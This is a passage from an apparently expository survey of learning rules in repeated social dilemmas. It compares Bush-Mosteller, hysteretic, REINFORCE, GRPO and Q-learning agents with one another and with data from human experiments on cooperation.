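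Lenient learning is a related approach in which an agent overlooks many bad results while an action is new to it and becomes stricter with experience, when its teammates have presumably stopped experimenting. Wei and Luke, in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, designed their version to counter "relative overgeneralization", in which agents settle for an action that works passably with many teammate choices and miss the best joint action. Researchers have also adapted hysteretic learning to neural networks. *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (2023) describes a version that replaces the single β with a series of precomputed rates, the last of them close to α.

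### Optimism in a social dilemma

All this work assumes that the agents share the same reward. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, a survey by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), also covers only fully cooperative games. In these games, the outcome an optimistic agent aims for is also the best one for its teammates, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma a player does best by defecting on a cooperator.

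In all three dilemmas, a player earns more when its partner cooperates, whichever action the player takes. For a hysteretic learner that does not condition its move on earlier rounds, the good surprises are therefore the rounds in which its partner cooperated. With α ten times β, the learner would end up valuing its actions as if each of those rounds had happened ten times. By this calculation, if the partner cooperates half the time, the learner would act as though it did so 91% of the time.

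In the prisoner's dilemma, hysteretic learning raises the estimated value of both actions by the same amount, so the agent still prefers to defect. Facing that partner, an ordinary Q-learner values cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 2.5, while a hysteretic one values them at 2.7 and 3.7.

Optimism helps in Stag Hunt, as it does in teams. An ordinary learner prefers the stag only if its partner hunts it more than half the time, while a hysteretic learner needs its partner to do so in just one round in eleven. The same bias is dangerous in Chicken. An ordinary learner prefers to swerve if the other driver swerves less than half the time, but a hysteretic learner prefers to swerve only if the other driver swerves in fewer than one meeting in eleven. If two hysteretic drivers each swerved at that threshold rate, they would crash in 83% of their meetings.

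The ranking of the games is the same for hysteretic learners as for Bush-Mosteller learners with two learning rates. Extra weight on good outcomes favours cooperation in Stag Hunt and hinders it in Chicken. The two rules differ slightly in the prisoner's dilemma, where the extra weight lowers average cooperation among Bush-Mosteller learners but leaves hysteretic learners' preference for defection unchanged.

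Few existing experiments could check these predictions. Recent work still presents optimism as helping coordination. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) recommends hysteretic rates because they keep agents from discarding a good action too early while others explore. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds optimism into policy-gradient training by weighting each agent's evaluation towards joint actions with higher possible returns, and describes the effect as a cooperative bias. That description fits a team or a Stag Hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma an agent gets its highest return by defecting while its partner cooperates.

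Studies of learning speed in social dilemmas usually don't vary the learning rates for rewards and penalties separately. For example, *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) maps the combinations of learning rate and weight on future rewards at which two Q-learners cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but each agent uses the same learning rate for all outcomes.

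Other researchers change the rewards. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, let agents in a social dilemma reward or penalise each other. An agent that did better than it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. If a defector gets 4 from a partner whose average is 0, the defector ends up with 0 and the partner with 4. Defection then brings a penalty that the original game lacks, and the agents can learn from it with any ordinary method. But the agents must exchange messages and accept the adjusted rewards. Altmann and colleagues prove that the scheme makes cooperation the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma, but not that learners will converge to it.

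*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) comes closer to the question of unequal learning rates. It studies a population that plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma with strategies that respond to the partner's last move. Each agent adjusts its strategy in the direction that most increases its own payoff. When all agents learned at the same speed, the population ended in constant defection. When learning speeds differed between agents, it settled on generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection, and payoffs came close to the best the group could achieve. However, the speeds differed between agents, not between an agent's reactions to good and bad outcomes. A population with equal speeds also avoided constant defection and reached a similar mix of strategies when its learning included small random disturbances.

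## How well the rule predicts people in repeated dilemmas

Bush and Mosteller built their model to describe how people and animals learn, and researchers have since compared it with people's choices in social dilemmas. A simulation that reproduces a pattern seen in people is weak evidence for the rule, because other rules may produce the same pattern. A stronger test is to fit the rule and competing rules to people's choices, then check how well each predicts choices left out of the fitting.

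### Conditional cooperation from payoffs alone

In group experiments, many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate more after rounds in which more of the others cooperated. Some experiments have found "moody" conditional cooperation, in which people respond this way mainly if they themselves cooperated in the last round. After defecting, they cooperate about equally often whatever the others did, or slightly less often if many of the others cooperated.

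In *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) obtained both patterns without players observing the others. They used a Bush-Mosteller variant whose players know only their own last action and payoff. Each of 100 simulated players on a grid played the prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours for 25 rounds, choosing one action for all four. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 5, 3, 1 and 0, averaged over the neighbours. The players had a fixed aspiration level A, used the same tanh stimulus as Masuda and Nakamura's learners, and took the opposite of their intended action 20% of the time.

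With A = 0.5, the payoffs explain the moody pattern. A cooperator whose neighbours all defect gets 0, which is a penalty. One cooperating neighbour raises its average payoff to 0.75, a small reward, and four raise it to 3. So a cooperator becomes more likely to cooperate again when more neighbours cooperate, although it never observes them. A defector gets at least 1, so defection is always rewarded, and more strongly when more neighbours cooperate. This lowers its probability of cooperating, but usually not by much, because most players who have just defected were already unlikely to cooperate.

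The patterns appeared when A was between 0 and 1 and the players reacted strongly enough to payoffs. They also appeared in groups of five without a grid, and when up to half the players always defected. They disappeared when A was 2. In that case, players whose neighbours had all defected were more likely to cooperate after defecting than after cooperating, the opposite of what people do.

Stochastic collusion guarantees an escape from mutual defection only when aspiration levels are above the maximin, which is 1 in this game. The aspiration levels that reproduce moody cooperation are below 1, which makes stochastic collusion a less convincing explanation of human cooperation.

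### A test on 200 students

In *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017) fitted the rule to the choices of 200 students at Hokkaido University. The students played two games in groups of four, for 20 rounds each. In the prisoner's dilemma, each had 25 yen per round and could pay 15 yen to give each of the other three 10 yen. In the public goods game, each contributed any amount up to 25 yen to a pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. Half of the students kept the same partners throughout a game and half got new ones every round. Before each new choice, they saw what everyone in their current group had done and earned in the last round, so they could respond to the others directly.

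Cooperation declined over time in both games, but students with fixed partners cooperated more than those with changing partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, only students with fixed partners cooperated conditionally. The moody pattern differed from the one in earlier experiments because students who had just defected still responded to the others' cooperation, although they cooperated less overall.

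Horita and colleagues compared four models. In the first, cooperation depends only on how much the others cooperated in the last round. The second adds the player's own last action. The third is the Bush-Mosteller rule with a fixed aspiration level, and the fourth is a version of Roth-Erev learning in which old payoffs gradually lose weight. The table gives each model's Akaike information criterion, a score that falls when the model makes the observed choices more probable and rises with each adjustable parameter. Lower scores are better, and only differences within a row matter.

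| Game and partners | Conditional cooperation | Moody conditional cooperation | Bush-Mosteller | Roth-Erev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, fixed | 2,423 | 2,037 | 1,901 | 1,899 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, changing | 2,279 | 1,869 | 1,522 | 1,611 |
| Public goods game, fixed | 1,316 | 715 | 820 | 745 |
| Public goods game, changing | 757 | −160 | −218 | −222 |

The Bush-Mosteller rule fitted best only in the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, where there was no conditional cooperation to explain. Roth-Erev learning fitted slightly better in two of the other cases. In the public goods game with fixed partners, both Roth-Erev learning and the moody model fitted clearly better than Bush-Mosteller.

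The fitted aspiration levels were below the lowest payoff a student could receive, so no outcome acted as a penalty. The fitted players were effectively Cross learners, without the penalties that start stochastic collusion.

Such a player's probability of cooperating is a running average of its own past choices, and payoffs affect only how much each choice counts. The rule may therefore have fitted well because people tend to repeat their choices. Students who cooperated often in the prisoner's dilemma also tended to contribute more in the public goods game, with a correlation of 0.28 for fixed partners and 0.58 for changing ones. This suggests lasting differences between people. The two conditional models cannot track these differences well, because one ignores the player's own past and the other includes only the last round. A model of pure habit, in which people repeat past choices whatever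 they earned, would have helped to separate habit from reinforcement, but it was not among the four models.

Horita and colleagues tested the models on the same choices they had used to fit them. Even on those choices, the Bush-Mosteller rule's mean squared error in the prisoner's dilemma was 0.16 with fixed partners and 0.13 with changing ones. Predicting a 50% chance of cooperation every time would give an error of 0.25.

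### Fixed neighbours

Evolutionary game theory predicts that cooperation does better when players keep the same neighbours, because cooperators can then cluster together. This effect, called network reciprocity, was missing from many experiments with people. In 2014 David Rand and colleagues found it in games where the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperating exceeded the number of neighbours.

Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, simulated Bush-Mosteller players on a ring. With two neighbours each and a benefit six times the cost, players cooperated more when they kept their positions than when positions were shuffled every round. Keeping the same neighbours made little difference when the benefit was only twice the cost, and it mattered less as the number of neighbours grew.

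The simulated effects go in the same direction as the experimental ones, but Ezaki and Masuda did not fit the rule to people's choices. Evolutionary theory also predicts that the effect depends on the benefit-to-cost ratio and the number of neighbours, so the match is weak evidence for one explanation over the other. The main example uses an aspiration level above the payoff for mutual defection, whereas the moody pattern required one below it.

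### Reactions to a shared loss

In the Hamburg experiment of Köke, Lange and Nicklisch (2017), in *Adversity is a school of wisdom*, chance sometimes changed the payoff that followed a given set of choices. In each round, four players had 25 tokens each and could pay 5 to protect the group against a loss that would hit all of them. The 280 students each played under one of four conditions:

- The loss was certain, and each cooperator reduced it from 10 tokens by 2.
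- The loss had a 50% chance of occurring, and each cooperator reduced its size from 20 tokens by 4.
- The loss was always 20 tokens, and each cooperator reduced its 50% chance of occurring by 10 percentage points.
- The loss worked as in the third condition, but players also learned after each round whether it would have occurred with any other number of cooperators.

A given number of cooperators produced the same expected payoffs in all four conditions, yet average cooperation was 26%, 38%, 59% and 54% respectively. The published version, *Cooperative protection against stochastic losses*, reports that damage made defectors more likely to switch to cooperation and cooperators less likely to continue. A Bush-Mosteller learner with a moderate aspiration level would react this way. When cooperation affected the chance of damage, a defector ended the round with 25 tokens if there was no damage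 and 5 if there was, and a cooperator with 20 or 0. For a player with an aspiration level of A = 10, damage would therefore penalise either action, and no damage would reward either.

The share of players who cooperated in the next round supports this more clearly for cooperators than for defectors:

| What cooperation reduced | Defectors, after damage | Defectors, after no damage | Cooperators, after damage | Cooperators, after no damage |
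|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the damage | 16% | 17% | 65% | 76% |
| Chance of damage | 22% | 13% | 79% | 90% |
| Chance of damage, with extra feedback | 23% | 31% | 68% | 74% |

After controlling for the other players' cooperation, Köke and colleagues found that damage made defectors significantly more likely to switch in the first two rows, but not in the third. They had no clear explanation for the 31%. The extra feedback did not change anyone's payoffs, so a player who learned only from its own payoffs would have reacted the same way without it.

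Köke and colleagues explain their results with "impulse balance" learning instead of the Bush-Mosteller rule. After each round, the player compares its payoff with what the other action would have earned, and the better action gains strength in proportion to the difference. When cooperation only reduces the size of the damage, defecting always earns more, so cooperation fades. When cooperation reduces the chance of damage, it earns 15 tokens more than defection in the 10% of rounds where the player's own choice decides whether the damage occurs, and 5 tokens less in the other 90%. Cooperation thus gains 1.5 per round on average and defection 4.5, so a player who knew these differences would end up cooperating a quarter of the time. This agrees with the higher cooperation in the third and fourth conditions, though the students cooperated far more than a quarter of the time. The analysis does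 not fit the Bush-Mosteller rule to the same choices, so it does not show which rule describes those choices better.

### People who learn to cooperate when the models say they should not

The main objection to simple reinforcement models comes from Rapoport and Chammah's 1965 book on the prisoner's dilemma. In one of their experiments, pairs of people played 300 rounds with payoffs T, R, P and S of 10, 1, −1 and −10. They cooperated about 30% of the time in rounds 51 to 100 and more than 50% in the last 50 rounds. Erev and Roth point out in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (2007) that simple learning models predict a decline in cooperation.

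Erev and Roth also describe a replication by H. Danieli, in which cooperation reached 65% in the last 50 rounds. When Danieli instead shuffled partners within groups of four after every round, cooperation was only 15%. Erev and Roth conclude that simple models fail when two people can influence each other over time, but do much better when that influence is weak.

Under the plain Bush-Mosteller rule, stochastic collusion would raise cooperation far too slowly in this game. With A = 0, the stimuli are 1 for T, 0.1 for R, −0.1 for P and −1 for S, so a one-sided defection changes the players' cooperation probabilities much more than matching moves do. The self-correcting equilibrium is at a cooperation probability of about 0.19. With a learning rate of 0.5, a pair would need 41 matching moves in a row to climb from there to 0.9 without a setback, which has a chance of about one in 300 million.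 The rule's prediction is therefore close to Danieli's result for changing partners and far from the result for fixed pairs.

Two players who react as strongly as Masuda and Nakamura's learners, but keep A fixed at 0, would instead nearly always be cooperating within a few rounds, long before people did. Some intermediate strength of reaction might reproduce the average, so the objection does not rule out every version of the rule.

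Erev and Roth replied to the objection in a 2001 book chapter, *On simple reinforcement learning models and reciprocation in the prisoner dilemma game*. They proposed that people learn to choose among strategies such as tit-for-tat, not among single moves. Reinforcement could then favour cooperation, because a strategy's payoff depends on the partner's later reactions. Norman's simulated firms came to favour grim trigger for the same reason.

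How easily this happens depends on how long people keep a strategy before judging it. Suppose both players choose between tit-for-tat and constant defection and keep their choice for 10 rounds. With Rapoport and Chammah's payoffs, tit-for-tat earns more on average only if the partner chooses it more than half the time. With 50 rounds, that threshold falls to about 9%. The reply can therefore explain rising cooperation, but only after the theorist has decided which strategies people consider and how long they try each one, and a good fit is weaker evidence the more freely the theorist can choose these.

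Other experiments suggest that people learn more than a single probability of cooperating. Erev and Roth cite work in which people played a series of 10-round prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner, and knew when each game would end. With experience, they learned to cooperate in the early rounds and defect in the last ones. A Bush-Mosteller player can't learn this because it doesn't keep separate probabilities for early and late rounds.

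The same research tradition has also produced evidence for reinforcement. Psychologists have long known that learning slows when the reward for an action is partly random. In *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*, Bereby-Meyer and Roth found that noisy payoffs made people much worse at learning to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though they could see exactly what their partners had done. When people met a new opponent each time, noise kept cooperation higher by slowing its decline.

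In conflicts between groups, reinforcement may affect which leaders stay in office as well as which moves they make. Fischer and Suleiman (1997), in *Election Frequency and the Emergence of Cooperation in a Simulated Intergroup Conflict*, modelled two groups whose elected representatives play the prisoner's dilemma for a fixed term. A representative's results influence the members of her group and, as Suleiman and Fischer (2000) explain in *When One Decides for Many*, her chances of re-election, so she can lose office if mutual defection brings her group poor results. Fischer and Suleiman found that mutual cooperation could emerge and last, and that one election frequency made it most likely. Because these are simulations, they illustrate how reinforcement could work between groups but don't test whether it works that way among people.

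### What a test on an AI agent would need

Some AI researchers already use the rule in place of people. Kulkarni and Brunswicker (2024), in *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation*, trained an AI agent to encourage cooperation among three Bush-Mosteller players in a public goods game. Their evidence that these players behave like people is a visual comparison with published charts. An agent trained this way learns to influence players who follow the rule, so whether it would influence people equally well depends on how accurately the rule describes them.

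To test whether the rule describes an AI agent, researchers would need a complete log of its actions and payoffs in order, including any rounds played during training. They should also record what the agent could observe, since an agent that sees its partner's moves may respond to them directly.

The rule would then need to be compared with other models. Horita and colleagues' results suggest including Roth-Erev learning, conditional cooperation and a model of pure habit. Erev and Roth's reply adds a learner that chooses among strategies, and Köke and colleagues' experiment adds one that considers what the other action would have earned.

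Finally, the models should predict behaviour in games that were not used to fit them. Erev and Roth describe such a test on people, using ten randomly selected games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A learning model with parameters estimated from earlier experiments on individual decisions predicted a new pair's behaviour about as accurately as the average of 17 other pairs playing the same game. The Nash equilibrium prediction was only about as accurate as one based on observing a single other pair. The same method would work for the Bush-Mosteller rule and for social dilemmas, although this test used neither.

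Researchers can run some checks on an AI agent that are hard to run on people. They can often read its action probabilities directly instead of estimating them from single choices. They can also restart copies of the agent from the same state and give each copy a different payoff after identical moves by both players. If the payoff doesn't affect what the copies do next, the agent is not learning from rewards in that setting, however well the Bush-Mosteller rule fits its past choices.

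## Policy-gradient learners compared with Bush-Mosteller learners

Many current AI agents learn by policy gradients. A policy is the set of probabilities with which an agent chooses its actions. A policy-gradient method makes an action more likely if its reward exceeded a baseline and less likely if the reward fell short. This resembles the Bush-Mosteller rule, with reward minus baseline in place of the stimulus. But the aspiration level affects where slow Bush-Mosteller learners end up, while the baseline doesn't affect where slow policy-gradient learners end up. Slow policy-gradient learners that choose a single move each round in the prisoner's dilemma learn to defect whatever their baselines are.

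### The REINFORCE update

The simplest policy-gradient method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. An agent with two actions needs only one adjustable number, θ, which gives its probability of cooperating:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0 the agent cooperates half the time, and a higher θ means more cooperation. After a round with payoff u, the agent compares u with its baseline B and updates θ:

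- After cooperating, the new θ is θ + α(u − B)(1 − p).
- After defecting, the new θ is θ − α(u − B)p.

The step size α plays the same role as the learning rate l. The factors 1 − p and p come from a derivative that measures how strongly a change in θ affects the logarithm of the chosen action's probability.

When steps are small, p changes by p(1 − p) times the change in θ, so the two rules can be compared directly. In the table, g is the absolute value of the stimulus and d is |u − B|.

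| What happened | Bush-Mosteller change in p | REINFORCE change in p |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, good payoff | +(1 − p)lg | +p(1 − p)²αd |
| Cooperated, bad payoff | −plg | −p(1 − p)²αd |
| Defected, good payoff | −plg | −p²(1 − p)αd |
| Defected, bad payoff | +(1 − p)lg | +p²(1 − p)αd |

The signs agree in every row, but the sizes sometimes differ. In REINFORCE, a penalty is a negative reward, so good and bad payoffs for the same action have the same factor. In the Bush-Mosteller rule, the factor switches between 1 − p and p.

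This matters most for a player who almost always defects. Suppose p is 0.01, both players defect and receive 1, the aspiration level and the baseline are both 2, and l and α are both 0.5. The Bush-Mosteller player's probability of cooperating rises to about 0.26, while the REINFORCE player's rises only to 0.01005, so only the Bush-Mosteller player's change is large enough to start an escape from mutual defection.

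### Why the baseline cancels

Let u_C be the average payoff from cooperating and u_D the average payoff from defecting, given the other player's current behaviour. The agent cooperates with probability p and defects with probability 1 − p, so the expected change in θ is

p × α(u_C − B)(1 − p) − (1 − p) × α(u_D − B)p = αp(1 − p)(u_C − u_D)

B appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The proof requires only that B does not depend on the action the agent is about to take, so B can change from round to round or follow the agent's average payoff.

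In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the gap u_C − u_D is −1 whatever the other player does, so the expected change in θ is −αp(1 − p), which is negative at every p between 0 and 1. For a slow learner with α = 0.1, the probability of cooperating falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in about 130 rounds and to 0.01 in about 1,080.

In the other two games, the gap depends on the probability y that the partner cooperates. It is 1 − 2y in Chicken and 2y − 1 in Stag Hunt, so slow learners end up much as slow Cross learners do. The baseline doesn't affect the direction of learning in these games either.

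### Why the aspiration level does not cancel

If a Bush-Mosteller player treated penalties as rewards with the sign reversed, its probability of cooperating would change by (1 − p)ls after cooperating and by −pls after defecting, whether s was positive or negative. The expected change would be lp(1 − p) times the difference between the average stimulus after cooperating and the average stimulus after defecting. The aspiration level would cancel out of this difference, as the baseline does for a policy-gradient learner.

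The actual rule responds differently to penalties. After a penalty for either action, p ends up higher than in the imagined rule by (1 − 2p)l times the size of the penalty. (When p is above 0.5, this difference is negative.) The full expected change is therefore

lp(1 − p)(s_C − s_D) + l(1 − 2p)m

where s_C and s_D are the average stimuli from cooperating and defecting, and m is the average size of the penalty per round, counting rewards as zero. The second term pushes p towards 0.5. Its strength depends on how often the player receives penalties and how large they are, and both depend on the aspiration level.

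With A = 2 and two players who cooperate with the same probability p, the first term is −lp(1 − p)/2 and m is (1 − p²)/2. Near constant defection, the first term almost vanishes while the second stays close to l/2, so the players become more cooperative. The terms balance at p = 0.37, the self-correcting equilibrium. The next table gives the probability of cooperating that slow learners settle at in the prisoner's dilemma when both players start at 0.5 and use the same reference level.

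| Aspiration level or baseline | REINFORCE | Bush-Mosteller |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0.43 |

As the aspiration level rises further, the Bush-Mosteller value approaches 0.5, because a player for which every outcome is about equally bad keeps moving away from the action it just took.

Cross's rule, which has rewards but no penalties, belongs with the policy-gradient learners. Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, note that adding a constant to every payoff does not change its behaviour when steps are small. They then add a term, M(c − x), that pulls the learner towards a fixed mix of actions, where x is the probability of an action, c is its share in the mix and M is the strength of the pull. The modified learner stops slightly short of always defecting. With M = 0.05 and c = 0.5, slow learners in the game above would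 settle at about 2.4% cooperation.

The penalty term in the Bush-Mosteller rule has the same form, since l(1 − 2p)m equals 2lm(0.5 − p), but its strength varies with the outcomes. With A = 2, it is large when both players defect and disappears when both always cooperate, so it can push a pair out of defection without then disrupting their cooperation.

### Large steps and few samples

The baseline cancels only on average, and a learner that updates after every round uses one outcome at a time. Suppose both players cooperate half the time and α is 1. The table gives the change in θ after each of the four equally likely outcomes.

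| Outcome | B = 0 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Only the other defects | 0 | −1 |
| Only the player defects | −2 | −1 |
| Both defect | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Average | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Without a baseline, the player needs about 2.8 times as many rounds to estimate the average change equally well. With B = 2, matching moves raise cooperation and mismatches lower it, as in the Bush-Mosteller rule with A = 2, so the direction of a few updates is not enough to distinguish the two learners.

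Researchers usually justify baselines by this reduction in noise. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) found that baselines also affect learning in a way that noise cannot explain. The paper studied natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the chosen action, so that rare actions cause larger changes. A single learner chose among three actions with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The paper compared two baselines, equally far above and below the least noisy value, that produce the same amount of noise. All 15 runs with the high baseline found the best action, but some of the 15 with the low baseline settled on the action worth 0.7.

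When the baseline is low, most payoffs exceed it, so the learner repeats whatever it tried first. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. In a simpler test with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of 100 runs got stuck on the action that earned 0, and larger steps made this more common.

Earlier work proved that a single natural-gradient learner with positive rewards and no baseline can settle permanently on an inferior action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reviews that result and proves that the learner finds the best action with probability 1 if the baseline equals the learner's current expected reward and the step size is suitable. The updates are still extremely noisy when some action is rare, so the baseline must help by making them less aggressive.

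These theorems assume one learner with fixed average rewards, which doesn't hold when the partner is also learning. They still suggest how chance could again affect the outcome of a social dilemma. Cooperation is the inferior action for a single player in the prisoner's dilemma, so getting stuck on it is a failure, but two players who both get stuck on it do better than if both defected.

Two natural-gradient learners with a fixed baseline B = 2 and step size α = 0.5, each starting with a 50% chance of cooperating, have about a 6% chance of both cooperating in every round. With α = 0.05, the chance is below one in ten billion. If each player's baseline instead equals its current expected payoff, the chance is zero at any step size. As cooperation becomes more common, the baseline rises towards 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation stops acting as a reward. Much the same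 happens to Bush-Mosteller learners whose aspirations follow experience.

Plain REINFORCE can't lock into cooperation even with B fixed at 2, because its updates shrink as p, the probability of cooperating, approaches 1. After 100 rounds of unbroken cooperation at α = 0.5, each player still defects with a probability of about 2%. That probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, too slowly to prevent another defection.

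### The group average in GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a policy-gradient method for training language models. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program or another model scores them. GRPO then subtracts a baseline, the group's average score, from each answer's score. In its original form, it also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

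Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem and only one is correct, with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives the correct answer a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the words of the correct answer more likely in that context and the words of the others less likely. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

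The group average includes the answer being evaluated, so the baseline depends slightly on the action. This has little effect, because an answer's score minus the average of all G answers equals (1 − 1/G) times the difference between its score and the average score of the others. With four answers, the expected update before dividing by the standard deviation is therefore three quarters of the ordinary policy gradient, in the same direction.

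Suppose an agent samples two cooperations and two defections in the prisoner's dilemma, against a partner who makes the same move all four times. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 for each cooperation and 4 for each defection, an average of 3.5. If the partner defects, it gets 0 for each cooperation and 1 for each defection, an average of 0.5. Either way, each defection is 0.5 above the average and each cooperation 0.5 below it, so the agent learns to defect.

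When all four samples end in mutual defection, each payoff equals the average of 1, so the GRPO agent doesn't change its policy. A Bush-Mosteller player with an aspiration level of A = 2 would become less likely to defect, because the payoff is below that level. The GRPO agent's policy also stays the same when all four samples end in mutual cooperation. Because its baseline comes from the same group of samples, the agent learns which actions did better than the others, but not whether all of them went badly.

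GRPO also limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer, and its original version pulls the model back towards a reference copy of itself. That pull resembles the one Bauer and colleagues add to Cross's rule. GRPO's pull could keep an agent from always defecting if the reference copy sometimes cooperates, but it does not grow stronger when payoffs are poor.

### Policies that respond to past moves

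Each learner so far has had a single probability of cooperating. The payoff gap can change sign if the partner's next move depends on the learner's last one and the learner credits each move with later payoffs as well as the immediate one. In longer tasks, REINFORCE credits later payoffs by replacing u with the total reward that follows an action.

Cooperating instead of defecting against tit-for-tat lowers a learner's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 3 in the next round. Other partners respond less reliably. Let r be the partner's reciprocity, which is its probability of cooperating after the learner cooperates minus its probability of cooperating after the learner defects. Cooperating once more then lowers the learner's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 3r on average in the next round, a net gain if r exceeds 1/3. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* derives the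 general condition: cooperating more raises a player's long-run payoff only if the partner's reciprocity exceeds the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit. A selfish learner therefore has no reason to cooperate with a partner who always cooperates or one who always defects, because r = 0 for both.

This makes lasting cooperation possible, but isolated pairs rarely learn it. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* reports simulations of 500 fixed pairs with randomly chosen memory-one strategies and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After about every 10,000 rounds, each player adjusted its strategy slightly in the direction that would most increase its own payoff. The average payoff ended only slightly above 1, because few pairs learned to cooperate.

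The starting level of cooperation does not predict the result. Two players who begin with tit-for-tat keep cooperating. Two who begin by cooperating unconditionally also start with a payoff of 3 each, but they learn to exploit each other and end in mutual defection.

### Populations with brief encounters

When the same simulation paired the 1,000 learners with new random partners before every adjustment, their average payoff first fell and then rose to 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. The learners did not choose their partners, although the paper describes the effect as flexibility in partner choice.

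Most learners drift towards defection at first because most strategies they meet don't reward cooperation. A few remain close to tit-for-tat. Once defection is common, these players gain by becoming a little more cooperative and forgiving with one another, and their reciprocity gives the defectors they meet a reason to cooperate. Forgiveness stops rising before it becomes easy to exploit. Learners also reached good outcomes without exact calculation, by trying a random nearby strategy and keeping it only if it earned a higher payoff.

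Populations with randomly changing partners also reached the best average payoff in the versions of Chicken tested and in many Stag Hunts. They did badly in a game where two players do best by choosing different actions, with payoffs of 3 and 2. Players who keep changing partners cannot settle who takes which role, as fixed pairs can. Changing partners also does not help if everyone begins by always defecting, because nobody rewards cooperation.

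These results require memory of past moves. In a prisoner's dilemma played once with each partner, the payoff gap is −1 whoever the partner is and however large the population. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2026), in *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 200,000 learners in such one-shot encounters. Learners that took account of their opponents' learning promoted cooperation in Stag Hunt but delayed it in Hawk-Dove (also called Chicken). In both games, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the gap depends on what others do.

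### Populations with different learning speeds

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* has each of its 2,500 learners play all the others instead of meeting them at random. The learners then all adjust their strategies at once, using the exact average effect of a strategy change on their own payoff. Each strategy consists of two probabilities of cooperating, one after the other player cooperated and one after the other player defected. The second probability measures forgiveness. The benefit of cooperating is twice its cost, so the threshold for reciprocity is one half.

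When all agents had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting. When the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, it approached a generous tit-for-tat strategy that forgives about half of all defections.

In both cases forgiveness collapsed first. The early adjustments also made players less willing to return cooperation, but slow learners changed little at this stage. By the time slow learners had lost their forgiveness, most of the population was defecting, and learning against defectors hardly affected how they responded to cooperation. Some slow learners therefore still returned cooperation reliably, and other players could gain by cooperating with them. When all players learned at the same speed, too few such reliable cooperators remained.

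Differences in learning speed during this early phase, not later ones, determined whether a population first reached generous tit-for-tat. A mixed-speed population still reached it when all learners were given the same, sufficiently low rate after forgiveness had collapsed. A population that started with equal rates did not reach it, even when learners were given different rates at that point. Differences in speed also helped populations recover from small disturbances later. Mixed-speed populations returned to high reciprocity in all 500 simulations, and equal-speed populations in none.

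Small random changes to every update also brought a population with equal learning rates close to generous tit-for-tat, but they did not keep most isolated pairs cooperating. By step 1,240, cooperation had fallen below 5% in 98.9% of 1,000 noisy pairs, while the other 1.1% stayed near full cooperation. Group size also mattered when agents learned at different speeds. Populations of ten had varied outcomes at many benefit-to-cost ratios, while populations of 1,000 almost always ended the same way at a given ratio.

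The failure of equal learning rates to produce cooperation seems to conflict with the brief-encounter simulations, where everyone learned at the same speed and still came to cooperate. The results probably differ partly because the models treat players who already defect as much as they can differently. In the brief-encounter model, a constant defector does not change after meeting another defector but becomes slightly more cooperative after meeting a reciprocator. When learners instead average over the whole population before adjusting, the many defectors outweigh the few reciprocators. The payoffs and starting strategies also differed, so a direct test would have to vary one feature at a time.

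Neither model trains agents on sampled rewards as REINFORCE does. The second model's random changes have the same typical size for every strategy, whereas the noise in REINFORCE depends on the agent's current probabilities and shrinks as the agent's behaviour becomes nearly certain. The success of noisy populations therefore doesn't show that sampled policy gradients would rescue cooperation in the same way.

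## Q-learning agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A Q-learning agent estimates the long-run value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate, whereas Bush-Mosteller and policy-gradient learners adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Its behaviour can therefore stay the same for many rounds and then change suddenly when one estimate overtakes another. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some pairs of Q-learners cooperate most of the time and others learn to always defect. The outcome depends on the payoffs, what the agents remember and how often they explore.

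### The update and its reference level

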